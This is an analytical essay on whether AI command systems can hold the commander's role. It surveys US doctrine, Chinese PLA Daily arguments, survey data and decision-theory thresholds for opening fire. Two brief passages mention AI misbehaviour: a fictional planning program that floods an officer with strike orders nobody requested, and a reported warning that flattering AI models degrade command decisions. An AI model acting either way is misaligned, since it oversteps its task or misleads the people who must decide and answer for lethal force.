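# Human Subjectivity and AI Command Systems: The Argument for Human-Machine Hybrid Command

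## What commanders do, what AI command systems do, and what "subjectivity" means

An AI command system is software that does part of the work of military command, such as sorting incoming reports, proposing a plan or choosing one. Armed forces in the United States and China are experimenting with such systems, and some are already in service. A number of military writers, especially in China but also in the United States and Europe, argue that these systems cannot command, because command requires someone who sets the aim, judges, acts and takes responsibility for the act. Most of these writers favor hybrid command, in which people and machines share the work of reaching a decision but a person should still make it. Few want to keep the software out of headquarters. The dispute is about what a commander contributes that a machine cannot, and whether the person in a hybrid arrangement still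 contributes it.

Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, invent a case that raises most of the issues. Lieutenant Colonel Rostova is on duty in a US corps command post when a system called ARGUS, which has made correct calls all week, detects a drone swarm in NATO airspace over the Baltics. It reports 98.7% confidence and recommends lethal counter-fire. Rostova wants a ground unit to look first, but jamming has cut off the whole sector. ARGUS estimates the added risk to NATO forces at 42% for every minute of delay. A second system then shows a larger swarm heading for Romanian airbases, and a third, a planning program, fills her screen with draft strike orders that nobody requested. She suspects a probe meant to bait NATO into firing first. She has sixty seconds on a timer, and the story ends soon after the timer reaches thirty, with her cursor over the button. Wilcox and Metcalf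 wrote the story as a warning, so it isn't evidence of how real systems behave, but it is useful for defining the terms.

### Command, control and mission command

The US Army manual *Mission Command* (2019) defines command as the lawful authority over subordinates that comes with an officer's rank or appointment. Its elements are authority, responsibility, decision-making and leadership. Control is the regulation of forces so that they accomplish the mission as the commander intends, and it works through direction, feedback, information and communication. In other words, a commander decides what a force will do, answers for that decision, and uses control to carry it out and learn what happened.

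The manual distinguishes the "art of command" from the "science of control". (The 2019 edition still uses both phrases but no longer lists them as defined terms.) The art is the skilful exercise of authority through timely decisions and leadership, which officers learn through schooling and experience. The science covers what a staff can measure or look up, such as movement rates, fuel consumption, weapons effects and rules of engagement. Working out the swarm's flight path and arrival time is therefore science, while deciding whether shooting it down is worth the risk of a war is art. The Army acknowledges that control also takes some art, since someone has to judge what subordinates can manage and where friction will arise.

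According to the manual, command is more art than science partly because it depends on "actions only human beings can perform". If this is a definition, it rules out machines by stipulation, and anyone who thinks machines might be capable of such actions will want a reason why they aren't. The closest thing to a reason is the Army's view that war is a clash of wills that no machine or calculation can precisely control, but this is a reason to doubt that anyone, including human planners, can control war precisely.

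Mission command means leading by stating the purpose and limits of a task and leaving its execution to trusted subordinates. Prussian reformers developed the idea, under the name *Auftragstaktik*, after Napoleon beat their army at Jena. They had seen that officers in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff did. The US Army has a rule that nearly fits Rostova's situation. Subordinates who cannot reach their commander, and who face a threat or a fleeting opportunity, must act on their own initiative, provided they stay within the commander's intent, meaning the stated purpose and the desired end state. If in doubt, they should act. Rostova must still judge whether to fire, because holding fire may be the disciplined choice if the corps commander's intent is to avoid a wider war. The rule depends on a subordinate who understands the purpose and can tell when the written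 plan no longer serves it.

### From sorting data to opening fire

AI command systems can be ranked by how far they go from a report toward an act. The lowest-ranked systems sort data. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes MetaConstellation, a product of the US software company Palantir that combines satellite images, radar, ship-identification signals and social media posts. Image-recognition models pick out vehicles and structures, language-processing models search text for hostile actors and their locations, and users set the conditions that trigger an alert. Much of this rests on Palantir's own claims, and Wood and colleagues complain that journalists tend to repeat such claims without scrutiny.

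At the next level up, a system recommends a particular act. Tucker (2026) reports on such a tool in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*. "Agentic" means that the software takes a series of steps towards a goal without a person prompting each one. Systems that offer analysis or recommendations that a person can accept or reject are called decision-support systems, and armed forces have had simple ones since the 1970s.

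Machine planners, a level above these, generate whole courses of action. *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (Collins, 2026) reports that in the Air Force's 2025 DASH experiments, two companies' systems produced more than 6,000 solutions to 20 battlefield problems in one hour and ranked each against the situation and the commander's intent. That is about 300 solutions per problem, and an officer keeping pace would have three minutes for each problem, too little time to read them all. The officer sees the top of the list, so the ranking determines much of the choice, although the system's formal role is only to propose.

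A system at the next level makes the decision itself. CASAWI's *World’s First AI Military Commander Developed and Confined in a Chinese Lab*, a second-hand account, reports that Chinese researchers built an experimental "AI commander" to stand in for senior officers in large simulated battles, because the People's Liberation Army (PLA) has too few senior officers available to take part. The system commands only virtual forces.

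At the top of the ladder, the system carries out what it has chosen. *Human-Machine Fusion Intelligent Decision-Making*, a Chinese review of the field, lists Aegis, a shipboard combat system that can automatically detect, track and destroy aircraft, missiles and ships. When the machine's choice takes effect without a person deciding on it, the arrangement is machine command, even if only over a narrow field. Aegis can defend a ship but does not decide why the ship is there. Annett and Giordano (2025), in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, warn that autonomy in particular functions does not make a system autonomous as a whole. The ladder measures how far the machine goes, not how much depends on the decision. Wood and colleagues stress that an objection to a system on one rung does not always hold for a system on another. In Rostova's command post, the software maps threats,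 recommends fire and drafts plans. It does not choose or shoot, but she still has very little room left to decide.

### How a planner arrives at a plan

Most discussion of machine planners concerns two kinds. The first is the language model, which engineers train on a vast body of text to predict the next token (a word or part of one) from the text before it. A staff officer gives it the mission, the intent, the available forces and the latest reports as text, and it writes a plan token by token, basing each token on that input and the plan so far. This basic procedure does not guarantee that the trucks have enough fuel to reach the bridge, though developers may add training that rewards useful answers or connect the model to software that checks distances and supplies. Wilcox and Metcalf report that experiments at the US Army War College in 2025 found language models unreliable at calculation,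 at reasoning about geography and at remembering anything beyond the text they can process at once. They add that the technology has already advanced since then.

A self-play planner learns by playing both sides of a simulated battle. It starts out moving mostly at random, and after each round the training procedure makes the moves that led to higher scores more likely. After many rounds, it has a policy, a rule that maps each situation to the moves with the best expected score. It may also search ahead, playing out likely continuations before it chooses a move. The Go program AlphaGo Zero learned this way from the rules alone. The rules of Go are complete, but a war simulator relies on estimates of how units fight and enemies react. Wilcox and Metcalf object that simulations based on bad data teach the wrong lessons, and a planner trained at length in a faulty simulator will learn its faults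 thoroughly.

Both kinds of system get their aims from people, who write the order that the language model works from and the score that the self-play planner maximises. Those who deny that machines have aims of their own can cite this in support, but they need further argument, because a subordinate officer also receives a purpose from above.

### In, on and out of the loop

Another set of terms describes the person's role in the system's actions. A person is in the loop if the system cannot act until that person approves the action, and on the loop if the system acts by itself while the person watches and can intervene. The human is out of the loop if no person takes part once the system is running. *Human-Machine Fusion Intelligent Decision-Making* describes the person on the loop as having decision rights equal to the machine's, but the power to intervene seems much weaker than that.

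Wilcox and Metcalf don't say what happens when the timer reaches zero. Rostova is in the loop if nothing happens, and on the loop if the weapons fire unless she cancels. In both cases she has the same screen and the same few seconds to think.

### Three things that "subjectivity" can mean

In this debate, subjectivity (*zhutixing*, 主体性) means being the one who sets aims, judges, acts and answers for the act, rather than an instrument. It does not mean bias or personal taste. Writers who say machines lack subjectivity can mean three different things, and they often switch between them.

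Some writers use "subjectivity" to mean a mind that judges. James Johnson, in *Automating the OODA Loop in the Age of AI*, denies that AI can reliably complement people, let alone replace them, in understanding a strategic situation and making the judgements that inform command. (The OODA loop, which stands for observe, orient, decide and act, is a US officer's model of decision-making.) A writer in PLA Daily, the Chinese military's newspaper, argued that AI cannot replace human decision-making because it lacks self-awareness, according to The Star's *China's military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* (2025). Johnson's argument is about how well AI does the work, so good enough results would count against it. The PLA Daily argument is about self-awareness, which a machine could lack even if it passed every test of planning.

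Others use "subjectivity" to mean a will with something at stake. Wilcox and Metcalf write that good staff officers "own" a problem as if the outcome would affect them personally, and that good commanders have an emotional bond with their troops. ARGUS loses nothing if the Baltic goes to war. Major General John Cogbill of the US 11th Airborne Division had something similar in mind at a 2026 conference when he listed what AI cannot replace: "the command responsibility, the risk acceptance, the value-based basis" (EIN Presswire, *LANPAC 2026 Panel Emphasizes the Importance of Decision Superiority*, 2026). Only someone with something to lose can fully accept a risk. It is less clear that having a stake improves decisions, since fear for a career or a friend may make an officer decide worse.

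Cogbill's list also includes responsibility, which is a separate matter and requires a person whom others can hold to account. Under US Army doctrine, commanders can delegate authority but never responsibility, and the commander alone answers for what the command does or fails to do.

Rostova's case separates these even without the machine. She does the judging and has plenty at stake, but as the officer on duty she presumably holds any authority to open fire by delegation. She owes her commander an account of how she uses it, and the commander answers for the result, even if asleep at the time. So the Army already places responsibility on someone who made no judgement in the particular case. Why could a commander not answer in the same way for what a machine chose? One difference is that Rostova is herself accountable to the commander, while ARGUS is accountable to nobody. Whether that difference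 is enough to rule out machine command has to be argued separately from what "subjectivity" means.

### Absence and loss

The objection that AI threatens subjectivity in command contains two claims: that the machine never had subjectivity (the claim of absence), and that human commanders lose theirs by relying on the machine (the claim of loss).

In its remark about self-awareness, PLA Daily claims that AI lacks it. The newspaper's editors have for years printed the conclusion that AI cannot replace commanders. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, calls this conclusion a promise that they may no longer be able to keep.

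In *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) expect AI to erode what Carl von Clausewitz called *coup d'œil*, the trained glance that takes in a whole situation at once. Officers develop it through practice and keep it through experience, and AI could weaken it in several ways. One is automation bias, which means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. Another is that officers who all consult the same models stop noticing what those models miss. Theo Lipsky, a US Army captain writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, bases a similar worry on mission command, which trusts subordinates in order to use many minds close to the ground. An army that fields one model everywhere, he argues, gives them all the same adviser, and a lieutenant may believe it over his own eyes. Lipsky grants that human commanders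 make the same mistakes unaided. In June 2026 the South China Morning Post reported on a PLA Daily article warning that AI models that flatter their users degrade the quality of command decisions. These are all arguments about what is likely to happen. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat reason from Clausewitz and Lipsky from Tolstoy, and they don't measure how much judgement officers lose.

Either claim could be true without the other. If a machine judged as well as a good general, the claim of absence would be hard to defend, at least where it concerns judgement, but officers would have more reason to defer to the machine, and the loss might be greater. If machines have no subjectivity and headquarters use them only to work out fuel consumption, the claim of absence is true, but commanders lose little that matters.

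The usual answer to the claim of absence is hybrid command, which pairs the machine with a person who has what it lacks. The Modern War Institute's *Neocentaur* presents one such model, from the US Army War College, called "human-hybrid intelligence". The claim of loss is an objection to this same arrangement, because commanders can come to depend on a machine only if they work with it. Rostova is the kind of person hybrid command requires. She knows her job, cares how it ends and controls the button, but a week of correct calls, a set of finished orders and a timer all make her more likely to press it.

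## The Chinese military argument that only people can be the subject of command

Chinese military writers have argued since at least 2017 that command belongs to people. A PLA Daily article published on 31 December 2024 makes this case, partly on the grounds that AI lacks self-awareness. According to The Star, the article calls for AI to work alongside commanders, "enhancing rather than replacing human agency". It argues that AI's responses often lack originality because AI works within limits set in advance by its algorithms, while a commander can adapt to events and exploit an enemy's weakness. It also argues that AI cannot reflect on its actions or take responsibility for them. Because nobody can see how AI reaches its answers, the article concludes that a person should make the final decision as a safeguard against its errors.

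The objections that AI lacks originality and is a black box concern performance, and a planner that surprised experienced officers and showed its reasoning would answer them. The author seems to connect self-awareness to command through reflection, which lets commanders refine their plans as circumstances change. But software can also compare a result with its forecast and plan again without being aware of anything. The argument that AI cannot command because it lacks self-awareness therefore needs a further premise, that deciding takes a self and not merely a good procedure for choosing. Engineers cannot test that premise. Many of the Chinese writers who rely on something like it draw on Marxism.

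The author prefers a division of labor in which "humans plan and AI executes", but also recommends that machines analyse data and suggest actions while commanders decide. These arrangements differ because the machine starts work after the plan exists in the first, but before the commander decides in the second. The planning software that the US Air Force tried out in 2025 doesn't fit the first arrangement, but it fits the second as long as an officer picks from the options it lists. The author apparently considers both arrangements safe because a person has the last word in each. The article's example is missile defense, where even advanced systems typically wait for a human operator so that someone is accountable. The armed forces choose to keep the operator involved, since Aegis can run the whole sequence by itself.

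More recent articles put less weight on the machine's inner life. PLA Daily's *作战指挥素养何以应对算法挑战* (2026), on how command skill can meet the challenge of algorithms, credits algorithms with fast computation, pattern recognition and the ability to process masses of information. Its summary reserves four things for people: understanding complex situations, seeing into the nature of war, judging values and bearing final responsibility. PLA Daily's *透视智能化作战指挥的不确定性* (2026), on uncertainty in AI-assisted command, concedes that the technology has made the battlefield far more transparent, but argues that uncertainty has moved into every link of the chain of command in a form that is harder to see. That is a good reason to want someone who doubts the display, but a weaker reason to trust a commander to do so, because commanders are likely to miss uncertainty that is hidden.

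### People as the decisive factor

Mao Zedong gave the lectures published as *On Protracted War* in 1938, a year into the war with Japan. Some Chinese expected their country to lose because Japan was much better armed. Mao replied that weapons matter in war but people decide its outcome. He argued that a commander cannot go beyond what material conditions allow, but that conscious effort and skilful direction within those conditions can turn a possible victory into an actual one. Chinese Marxists call this power to change circumstances subjective initiative (主观能动性). On this view, a weapon's effect always depends on the people who use it.

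The link to AI is explicit in some of the articles surveyed in *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (Pollpeter and Kerrigan, 2021), a study for CNA, a US research organisation. Their writers invoke their Marxist and Maoist training when they insist that people will remain the "decisive factor" however far AI advances. One says that technology determines tactics but never becomes a tactic by itself: "It will always work through the subjective initiative of humans."

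Applying Mao's doctrine to AI command systems requires two assumptions that he did not have to make. The first is that a machine planner is a tool that people use, like a rifle or an aircraft. But a planner suggests what to do, so a commander who adopts its suggestion is using it differently from how a soldier uses a rifle. The second is that "people" means "commanders". Mao also meant the soldiers and the population, and he thought that China's greatest strength lay in mobilising them. His doctrine was largely about morale and popular support, and it does not cover who should choose between two plans at headquarters.

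The other arguments in the CNA survey vary in quality. Some writers point out that people will still have to design, build and manage intelligent weapons. That is true, but engineers could do this work without a human in command. Others argue that war remains a conflict between people, in which each side tries to influence a human enemy. Even so, a machine might be the better judge of how to do that. One author cites the PLA's history of beating stronger opponents through flexible strategy, which he says intelligent machines can neither imitate nor create. That history can't show whether machines are capable of such strategy, because no intelligent machines existed at the time. He also argues that every weapon has a weak point and that people will be better than machines at finding the weak points of the enemy's AI, a claim that exercises could test.

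Marxist writing also supports the other side. PLA Daily's *把握军事智能化发展时与势* (2026), on the timing and direction of the military's adoption of AI, opens with Friedrich Engels's remark that once armies use a technical advance, it changes how they fight almost by force, and often against their commanders' will. Engels did not mean that technology takes command, so a follower of Mao can accept the remark and hold that people act within the conditions technology sets. But this leaves open how much room people have to act. Rostova has subjective initiative in Mao's sense, and she has sixty seconds to use it. If faster weapons leave her successors with five seconds, the doctrine will still be true but will matter much less.

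### Computing and reckoning

Liu Wei, who studies human-machine systems at the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, makes a more technical version of the argument. In *关于智能的思考* ("Thoughts on Intelligence"), Liu (2026) defines intelligence as an ability to adapt that emerges when people, machines and their surroundings interact. He divides it into two sides, which he names by reversing a pair of Chinese characters. *Jisuan* (计算) is computing, which follows explicit rules from given inputs to a predictable result. *Suanji* (算计) ordinarily means scheming or plotting, but Liu uses it for purposeful reckoning that depends on context and that nobody can fully formalise. This reckoning draws on analogy, experience and intuition, and can be done with incomplete information. A person who reckons in this sense guesses how others will react, weighs interests and may hide his own intentions.

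Liu compares computing and reckoning to the wave and particle aspects of light, which belong to one thing and appear under different conditions. Newton needed mathematics to work out gravitation but, according to Liu, he also needed the hunch he got from the falling apple. In war, computing gives a commander the present situation, such as the weather and the positions of forces. The commander must then judge where the situation is heading, given what the enemy may do, and adjust his tactics. Liu's distinction is close to the US Army's division between the science of control and the art of command. Rostova's suspicion of a probe would count as reckoning.

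Liu argues for combining human and machine because computing alone cannot handle a complex and uncertain situation, while intuition and experience alone easily lead to misjudgement. In the combined system, the machine processes the data and the person makes the value judgements. He regrets that AI research has so far dealt only with what can be computed and has ignored the rest, or perhaps been unable to study it.

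The argument's weak point is the line between what machines can do and what they can't. In the same essay, Liu says that a deep-learning model shows flexible reasoning when it faces an unfamiliar task, and he counts this as reckoning. He also uses weather forecasting and traffic control, which computers largely carry out, as examples of judging where a situation is heading. If these examples count as reckoning, machines already do some of it, and the distinction does not separate them from people.

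"Cannot be fully formalised" is also ambiguous, since it may mean that nobody can write down the rules or that no machine can acquire the skill. Liu mentions a board-game player who starts by memorising recorded games and ends up with a feel for the position. The player probably couldn't state the rules behind that feel, but nobody gave AlphaGo Zero those rules either, and it still acquired the skill. Liu also appeals to Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which says that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains statements it can neither prove nor refute. He infers that human intelligence avoids this limit because it is open and not a closed logical system. But the theorem limits what a system can prove, and a planner, like a general, has to make good guesses about what will work without having to prove them.

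Liu's point about values survives these objections. He distinguishes computing, which deals with facts, from reckoning, which deals with what somebody wants. However well a machine planner forecasts, someone has to want something from the war. This supports human control over the aims of a campaign, but gives less support to human approval of every strike, because many of the questions that remain once the aims are settled are factual.

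Chen Feng, a commentator for the Chinese news site Guancha, makes the simpler claim that a model's training data limits what it can do. In Guancha's *В битве с ИИ человек пока побеждает* (2026), a Russian translation of his article, he grants that AI does staff work superbly and that an AI commander could beat a weak enemy, though a human could too. Against a better prepared enemy, he thinks, people win through invention, while AI only picks the best result from what it has learned. If the AI learns during the battle and gives new reports a lot of weight, false ones can mislead it, but if it gives them little weight, the mass of old data outweighs them.

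The dilemma is real, although human commanders face a version of it whenever a report contradicts what they expected. The claimed ceiling on AI is harder to defend. *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (Takagi, 2025) describes PLA Daily articles that cite AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned without human knowledge of the game and then defeated AlphaGo. Chen could reply that war, unlike Go, has no complete rules to learn from, but that objection applies to poor simulators and doesn't establish a ceiling on AI.

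### How common the view is, and what a newspaper can show

Three surveys give some idea of how often Chinese writers take this position. They count different things, so their figures cannot be combined to show a trend.

Pollpeter and Kerrigan searched six outlets connected to the Communist Party, the government or the PLA for "military intelligentization" and "intelligent warfare", the Chinese military's terms for adopting AI and for warfare organised around it. The search covered the period from 18 October 2017, when Xi Jinping called for faster progress in this field at a Party congress, to 1 December 2020. They found 52 articles, 69% of them in PLA Daily, and coded each by theme. Thirty-four discussed teamwork between humans and machines. Most writers on the subject wanted people to remain the dominant partner, above all in strategy, with looser control over machines in tactical combat,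 but a minority expected machines to replace people entirely. The number of articles that insisted on human command may therefore differ from 34.

Koichiro Takagi, a colonel in Japan's Ground Self-Defense Force, examined all the articles on military theory that PLA Daily published in 2023, about 370 in total. Of these, 132 dealt with the military use of AI and 40 with its use in decision-making, which came up more often than unmanned weapons (27) or any other use he counted. Some authors, though Takagi does not say how many, wrote that people will remain decisive because AI has no human-like consciousness, ethics or empathy and does not understand the laws of war. In at least one version of this argument, AI can approach human intelligence but not surpass it until a "technological singularity" arrives, so the argument depends partly on how good the machines become.

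Lim, a professor of international relations at Aoyama Gakuin University, collected more than 145,000 PLA Daily articles from January 2018 to June 2026 and selected about 57,000 that touch on AI, command or Party control. He then searched their full text for combinations of keywords. He counted an article as asserting the commander's authority if it explicitly gave a person the final decision or the responsibility for it, in phrases such as "the commander decides" or "human-in-the-loop". He found 45 such articles in 2018 and 153 in 2025.

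That is a 3.4-fold increase, but the newspaper's coverage of AI also grew. Articles that mention AI, intelligentization or unmanned systems rose from 967 to 2,513 over the same years, so the share asserting the commander's final authority went from just under 5% to about 6%. Lim adds that articles linking AI to command roughly tripled. Relative to those articles, the claim became only slightly more frequent. The figures show that the newspaper kept repeating the claim as its interest in AI grew, with little sign that it became more anxious about the issue. Lim warns that keywords measure how often the newspaper frames the issue in a certain way and are not a close reading of each article.

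All three surveys depend heavily on PLA Daily, the official newspaper of the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs and through which the Communist Party commands the armed forces. Nothing appears in the paper without authorisation, so a hundred articles by different officers are not independent opinions. Lim treats the articles as evidence of the PLA's public commitments, not of its officers' private beliefs. They also cannot show what the PLA buys or how its headquarters use the software.

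Articles in the military's journals sometimes differ from the newspaper's position. *Китайські військові підтверджують провідну роль штучного інтелекту у майбутніх війнах* (Syzov, 2026), a second-hand account in Ukrainian, reports that the major general in charge of the PLA's Army Engineering University wrote in *China Military Science* that algorithms should produce optimal plans and AI should automate decisions in real time. Other writers in the same journal called for people and machines to cooperate more closely in decision-making, with AI helping commanders to process information and draw up plans, which is much closer to the newspaper's position. An officer who reads both could reasonably conclude that the matter is still open.

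### Officers, the Party and foreign audiences

The argument's conclusion has stayed the same for years, although machines have improved and some of the reasons given for it have changed. This suggests that it also serves somebody's interests. The officer corps is an obvious candidate, because officers command for a living and have reason to say that nobody else can do it. Lim finds that the newspaper defends human command in operational language, such as references to the commander, the battlefield and the chain of command, well over 20 times as often as in the language of Party control. He warns against reading too much into the ratio, because professional responsibility and Party control are not separate in the Chinese military. He adds that when authors defend the commander's prerogatives, they also defend the standing of professional officers against encroachment by algorithms or politicians.

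The Party's interest is harder to work out. It controls the army through people, whom it can indoctrinate, promote, investigate and dismiss, and none of this works on a machine planner. The PLA has also traditionally counted political commitment among its advantages over richer opponents. One author in the CNA survey lists "indestructible political beliefs" among the qualities that let a weaker force win. Pollpeter and Kerrigan observe that widespread use of AI could reduce the value of political indoctrination and human will, which would give the Party a reason to keep people at the center. But a machine planner cannot plot against the leadership or build a faction, so a leader who feared his generals might well prefer one. Much depends on whether the leadership worries more about losing control of the machines or of the officers.

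China has also used the argument for human command to criticize the United States. In March 2026, a journalist asked China's defense ministry about reports that Washington had demanded unrestricted military use of American companies' AI. The spokesman, Jiang Bin, warned against giving algorithms power over life and death, according to Tencent News' *人工智能军事应用应坚持由人主导、防止失控* ("Military Uses of AI Should Remain Human-Led and Be Kept Under Control"). China made a limited commitment to human control in November 2024, when Xi and President Joe Biden agreed in Peru that people, not AI, should decide on the use of nuclear weapons, as The Star notes. But Pollpeter and Kerrigan found in 2021 that China's official position at the United Nations supported only limited arms control for autonomous weapons.

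These motives do not make the argument false, but the agreement among so many Chinese military writers would be stronger evidence for it if the writers had nothing to gain and their editors had been free to print the opposite.

### Purged commanders and unreliable reports

PLA Daily's line is hardest to reconcile with the Chinese leadership's recent removal of experienced commanders, whom the newspaper still describes as irreplaceable. On 24 January 2026 the defense ministry announced investigations into Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, its chief of joint staff. Lim describes them as the last two men at the top of the PLA with substantial operational experience. Only Xi and Zhang Shengmin remain of the commission's seven members. Zhang Shengmin made his career in discipline inspection and has never commanded troops in the field. Lim cites an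 estimate that barely a fifth of the military's key leadership posts have a permanent holder.

In *Foreign Affairs* in March 2026, Sam Bresnick, Emelia Probasco and Cole McFaul suggested a possible link between the removals and the interest in AI. They studied thousands of Chinese military procurement requests and found, as Lim reports, that the PLA was building prototypes for targeting, cyber operations, undersea tracking and decision support. They concluded that China's leaders do not fully trust the chain of command and may look to decision-support systems to make up for a "weak and inexperienced" officer corps. The requests are good evidence of what the PLA wants to buy but weaker evidence of its reasons, since an army with excellent officers would want much of the same equipment.

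Lim replies that PLA Daily contains almost no support for this idea, which he calls the substitution thesis. Whenever the newspaper discusses who holds authority, it says the commander makes the final decision, and it said so years before the latest purges. He argues that if AI is replacing commanders' judgement, the leadership is imposing this against the military's stated position, which is a reason to doubt that it will succeed. Pollpeter and Kerrigan had earlier found, similarly, that none of the 52 articles they reviewed proposed AI as a remedy for the "five incapables", a Chinese phrase for officers who cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intent, make operational decisions, deploy troops or handle the unexpected.

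The reply is less damaging than it looks. The newspaper says that the commander must have the final decision, which is compatible with the view of Bresnick and his colleagues that software may make up for the commander's weaknesses. An inexperienced general who accepts whichever plan the software ranks first still has the final decision in the newspaper's sense, so doctrine does not have to change. It is also difficult to set the institution against its leader when the newspaper belongs to a commission that Xi chairs. Lim says that silence in an official newspaper shows only what the institution permits itself to state. If so, the lack of articles in favor of substitution cannot tell us whether the leadership intends it.

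Lim's other objection does not depend on the newspaper's claims about authority. Decision-support systems draw on readiness assessments, logistics data and personnel records, all of which people write. Officers who have watched their superiors disappear have reason to report what the leadership wants to hear. The software then uses these false reports and, in Lim's view, makes them more dangerous because automated output looks certain. Systems that learn mainly from sensors, such as those for recognising targets or tracking submarines, are much less exposed because inflated readiness reports are not among their main inputs. The damage would fall mostly on the systems meant to compensate for weak commanders.

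There is some evidence that false reporting is a real problem. The Central Military Commission's new disciplinary regulations, issued at the end of 2025, warn against "false war-preparedness" and "fabricated training results". Lim also counts about 340 PLA Daily articles that connect AI with data quality or management, and finds that the term for data fabrication appeared six times in 2025 and 24 times in the first half of 2026. But he found no article that links the pressure to misreport with the data on which military AI would depend. The writers may not have seen the connection, or they may be unable to publish it because it would lead back to Xi's own campaign. Lim does not claim to know which. He also has not measured how far false reports have degraded any particular system, so the argument describes a likely mechanism rather than an observed failure.

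The same reports would mislead a human commander, so the objection alone does not favor people over machines. An experienced commander, however, can discount them because he once wrote such reports himself and knows which figures units tend to inflate. The purges have removed many of the people who could do this. Developers might train a model to make the same corrections, but they would need examples of reports known to be false, and someone in the PLA would have to be willing to identify those reports.

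## The argument that command needs judgement a machine lacks

A commander who knows which figures a unit tends to inflate, and discounts them, is exercising judgement. Several Western writers argue that machines lack this faculty and that nobody can command without it. Unlike PLA Daily's appeal to self-awareness, their argument is open to evidence. They do not all accept every step, but their case comes down to something like this:

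1. Commanders regularly face situations without close precedent, and their information is incomplete and sometimes false.
2. To decide well in such a situation, someone has to work out what is going on and how much each possible outcome matters.
3. Machines only extend patterns found in past data.
4. Extending past patterns can neither explain something new nor establish what an outcome is worth.
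5. Therefore machines cannot decide well in situations that commanders regularly face.

This favors human commanders only if people do better in the same situations, which most of these writers take for granted.

### Clausewitz on genius

The first premise comes largely from Clausewitz, the Prussian general whose *On War* appeared in 1832. He estimated that three quarters of the things a commander acts on lie in a fog of uncertainty. Commanders learn about their situation piecemeal, and what they learn keeps upsetting decisions they have already made. Clausewitz thought they needed two qualities to cope with this. One is *coup d'œil*, which originally meant an eye for ground and timing in battle. He extended it to the ability to glimpse some of the truth despite the uncertainty. The other is resolve, the courage to act on that glimpse when the reasons for acting are insufficient. Both are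 part of what he called genius, a combination of intellect and temperament suited to war.

Clausewitz thought that genius works outside the rules. *Artificial Intelligence in War* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2020) opens with a passage in which he denies that anyone can build a model of war that commanders can rely on at all times. But Clausewitz was attacking theorists who wanted to reduce war to fixed rules, so his objection doesn't automatically apply to machines that acquire skills nobody has written down, as AlphaGo Zero did.

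Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, argues that predictions based on past experience cannot anticipate when or how an enemy will act unconventionally. His examples are Germany's mobile offensives from 1939 and Ukraine's resistance to the Russian invasion of February 2022. Both surprised experienced people, so they support his claim about prediction but do not show that officers cope with such surprises better than a machine would.

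### What a prediction leaves undecided

Goldfarb and Lindsay, an economist and a political scientist, distinguish prediction from judgement in decision-making. Prediction is "the process of filling in missing information", which covers recognising a tank in a photograph as well as forecasting an attack. Judgement means specifying how good or bad each outcome would be. Machine learning has made prediction cheaper, and when a good gets cheaper, people want more of whatever they use with it, as cheap bread increases the demand for butter. Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore expect cheaper prediction to make human judgement more valuable.

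Their "judgement" is much narrower than Clausewitz's genius. An officer who senses that a retreat is a trap is filling in missing information, so *coup d'œil* falls mostly under prediction, which machines are making easier.

A small calculation shows what is left. A machine reports a probability p that a contact is hostile. Failing to fire on a hostile contact costs H, firing on a non-hostile one costs N, and a correct decision costs nothing. Holding fire then has an expected cost of pH, and firing has an expected cost of (1 − p)N. Firing is better only if pH is greater than (1 − p)N, which means that

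p > N / (N + H).

If H is 1, a commander in open war might set N at 4, judging it four times as bad to hit the wrong target as to miss an attacker. His threshold for firing is then 4/5, or 0.80. A commander in a tense peace, where a wrong shot could start the war, might set N at 49, which gives a threshold of 0.98. Suppose the machine gives both of them a probability of 0.95 that the target is an attacker. The first commander fires, because his expected loss is 0.20 if he fires and 0.95 if he holds fire. The second holds fire, because her expected loss is 2.45 if she fires and still 0.95 if she doesn't. Both decisions are correct, though the prediction is the same, because the commanders weigh the two errors differently.

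Rostova can use the same formula. If ARGUS's 98.7% is the true probability that the swarm is hostile, she should hold fire only if a wrong shot would be more than about 76 times as bad as a missed attack. A ratio that high isn't absurd when a wrong shot might start a war.

The example also suggests a limit to the claim that judgement grows in value. These two commanders disagree only when p lies between 0.80 and 0.98. If the machine improved until p was close to 0 or 1 for nearly every contact, they would almost always make the same choice, and it would matter less which of them was on duty. Goldfarb and Lindsay answer that an intelligent enemy will not leave the contacts so clear. If prediction makes targeting efficient, they expect the enemy to present targets that are more controversial and morally fraught. In the formula, the enemy can move p back toward the middle by disguising its forces,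 or raise N by placing them among civilians.

### Could somebody write the ratio down?

The formula needs only the ratio of N to H, which a senior commander could state in advance. Goldfarb and Lindsay accept this. Where someone can define exactly when to take an action, one act of judgement covers many cases, and the machines apply it. This encourages an organisation to concentrate decisions at the top. Rules of engagement already settle some of these judgements in advance. An order to fire only on aircraft that have crossed a certain line crudely fixes the ratio for people who won't have time to think about it.

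The difficulty is that the ratio depends on circumstances. The same swarm calls for different numbers over open sea, over a town and on the day after a ceasefire. A staff can write a number for each case, but only for cases it has foreseen. Goldfarb and Lindsay compare this with medicine, where some diagnoses lead straight to a treatment while the right treatment for diabetes or depression varies from patient to patient. For illnesses of that sort they would show the machine's prediction to a doctor and let the doctor decide. They sort military tasks by the same test, combined with the quality of the data:

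| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Payoffs easy to define** | Machines can take over (logistics, administration) | Automation is risky (targeting errors) |
| **Payoffs hard to define** | People and machines work together (intelligence, planning) | People have the advantage (strategy, command) |

Goldfarb and Lindsay (2021), in *Prediction and Judgment*, add that good data and clear judgement may both be missing in war, which would put much of what commanders do in the lower right of the table. The advantage they give people there is only relative to machines, because sparse data mislead officers too. The 2020 essay itself cites a large psychological literature on how badly people judge under such conditions.

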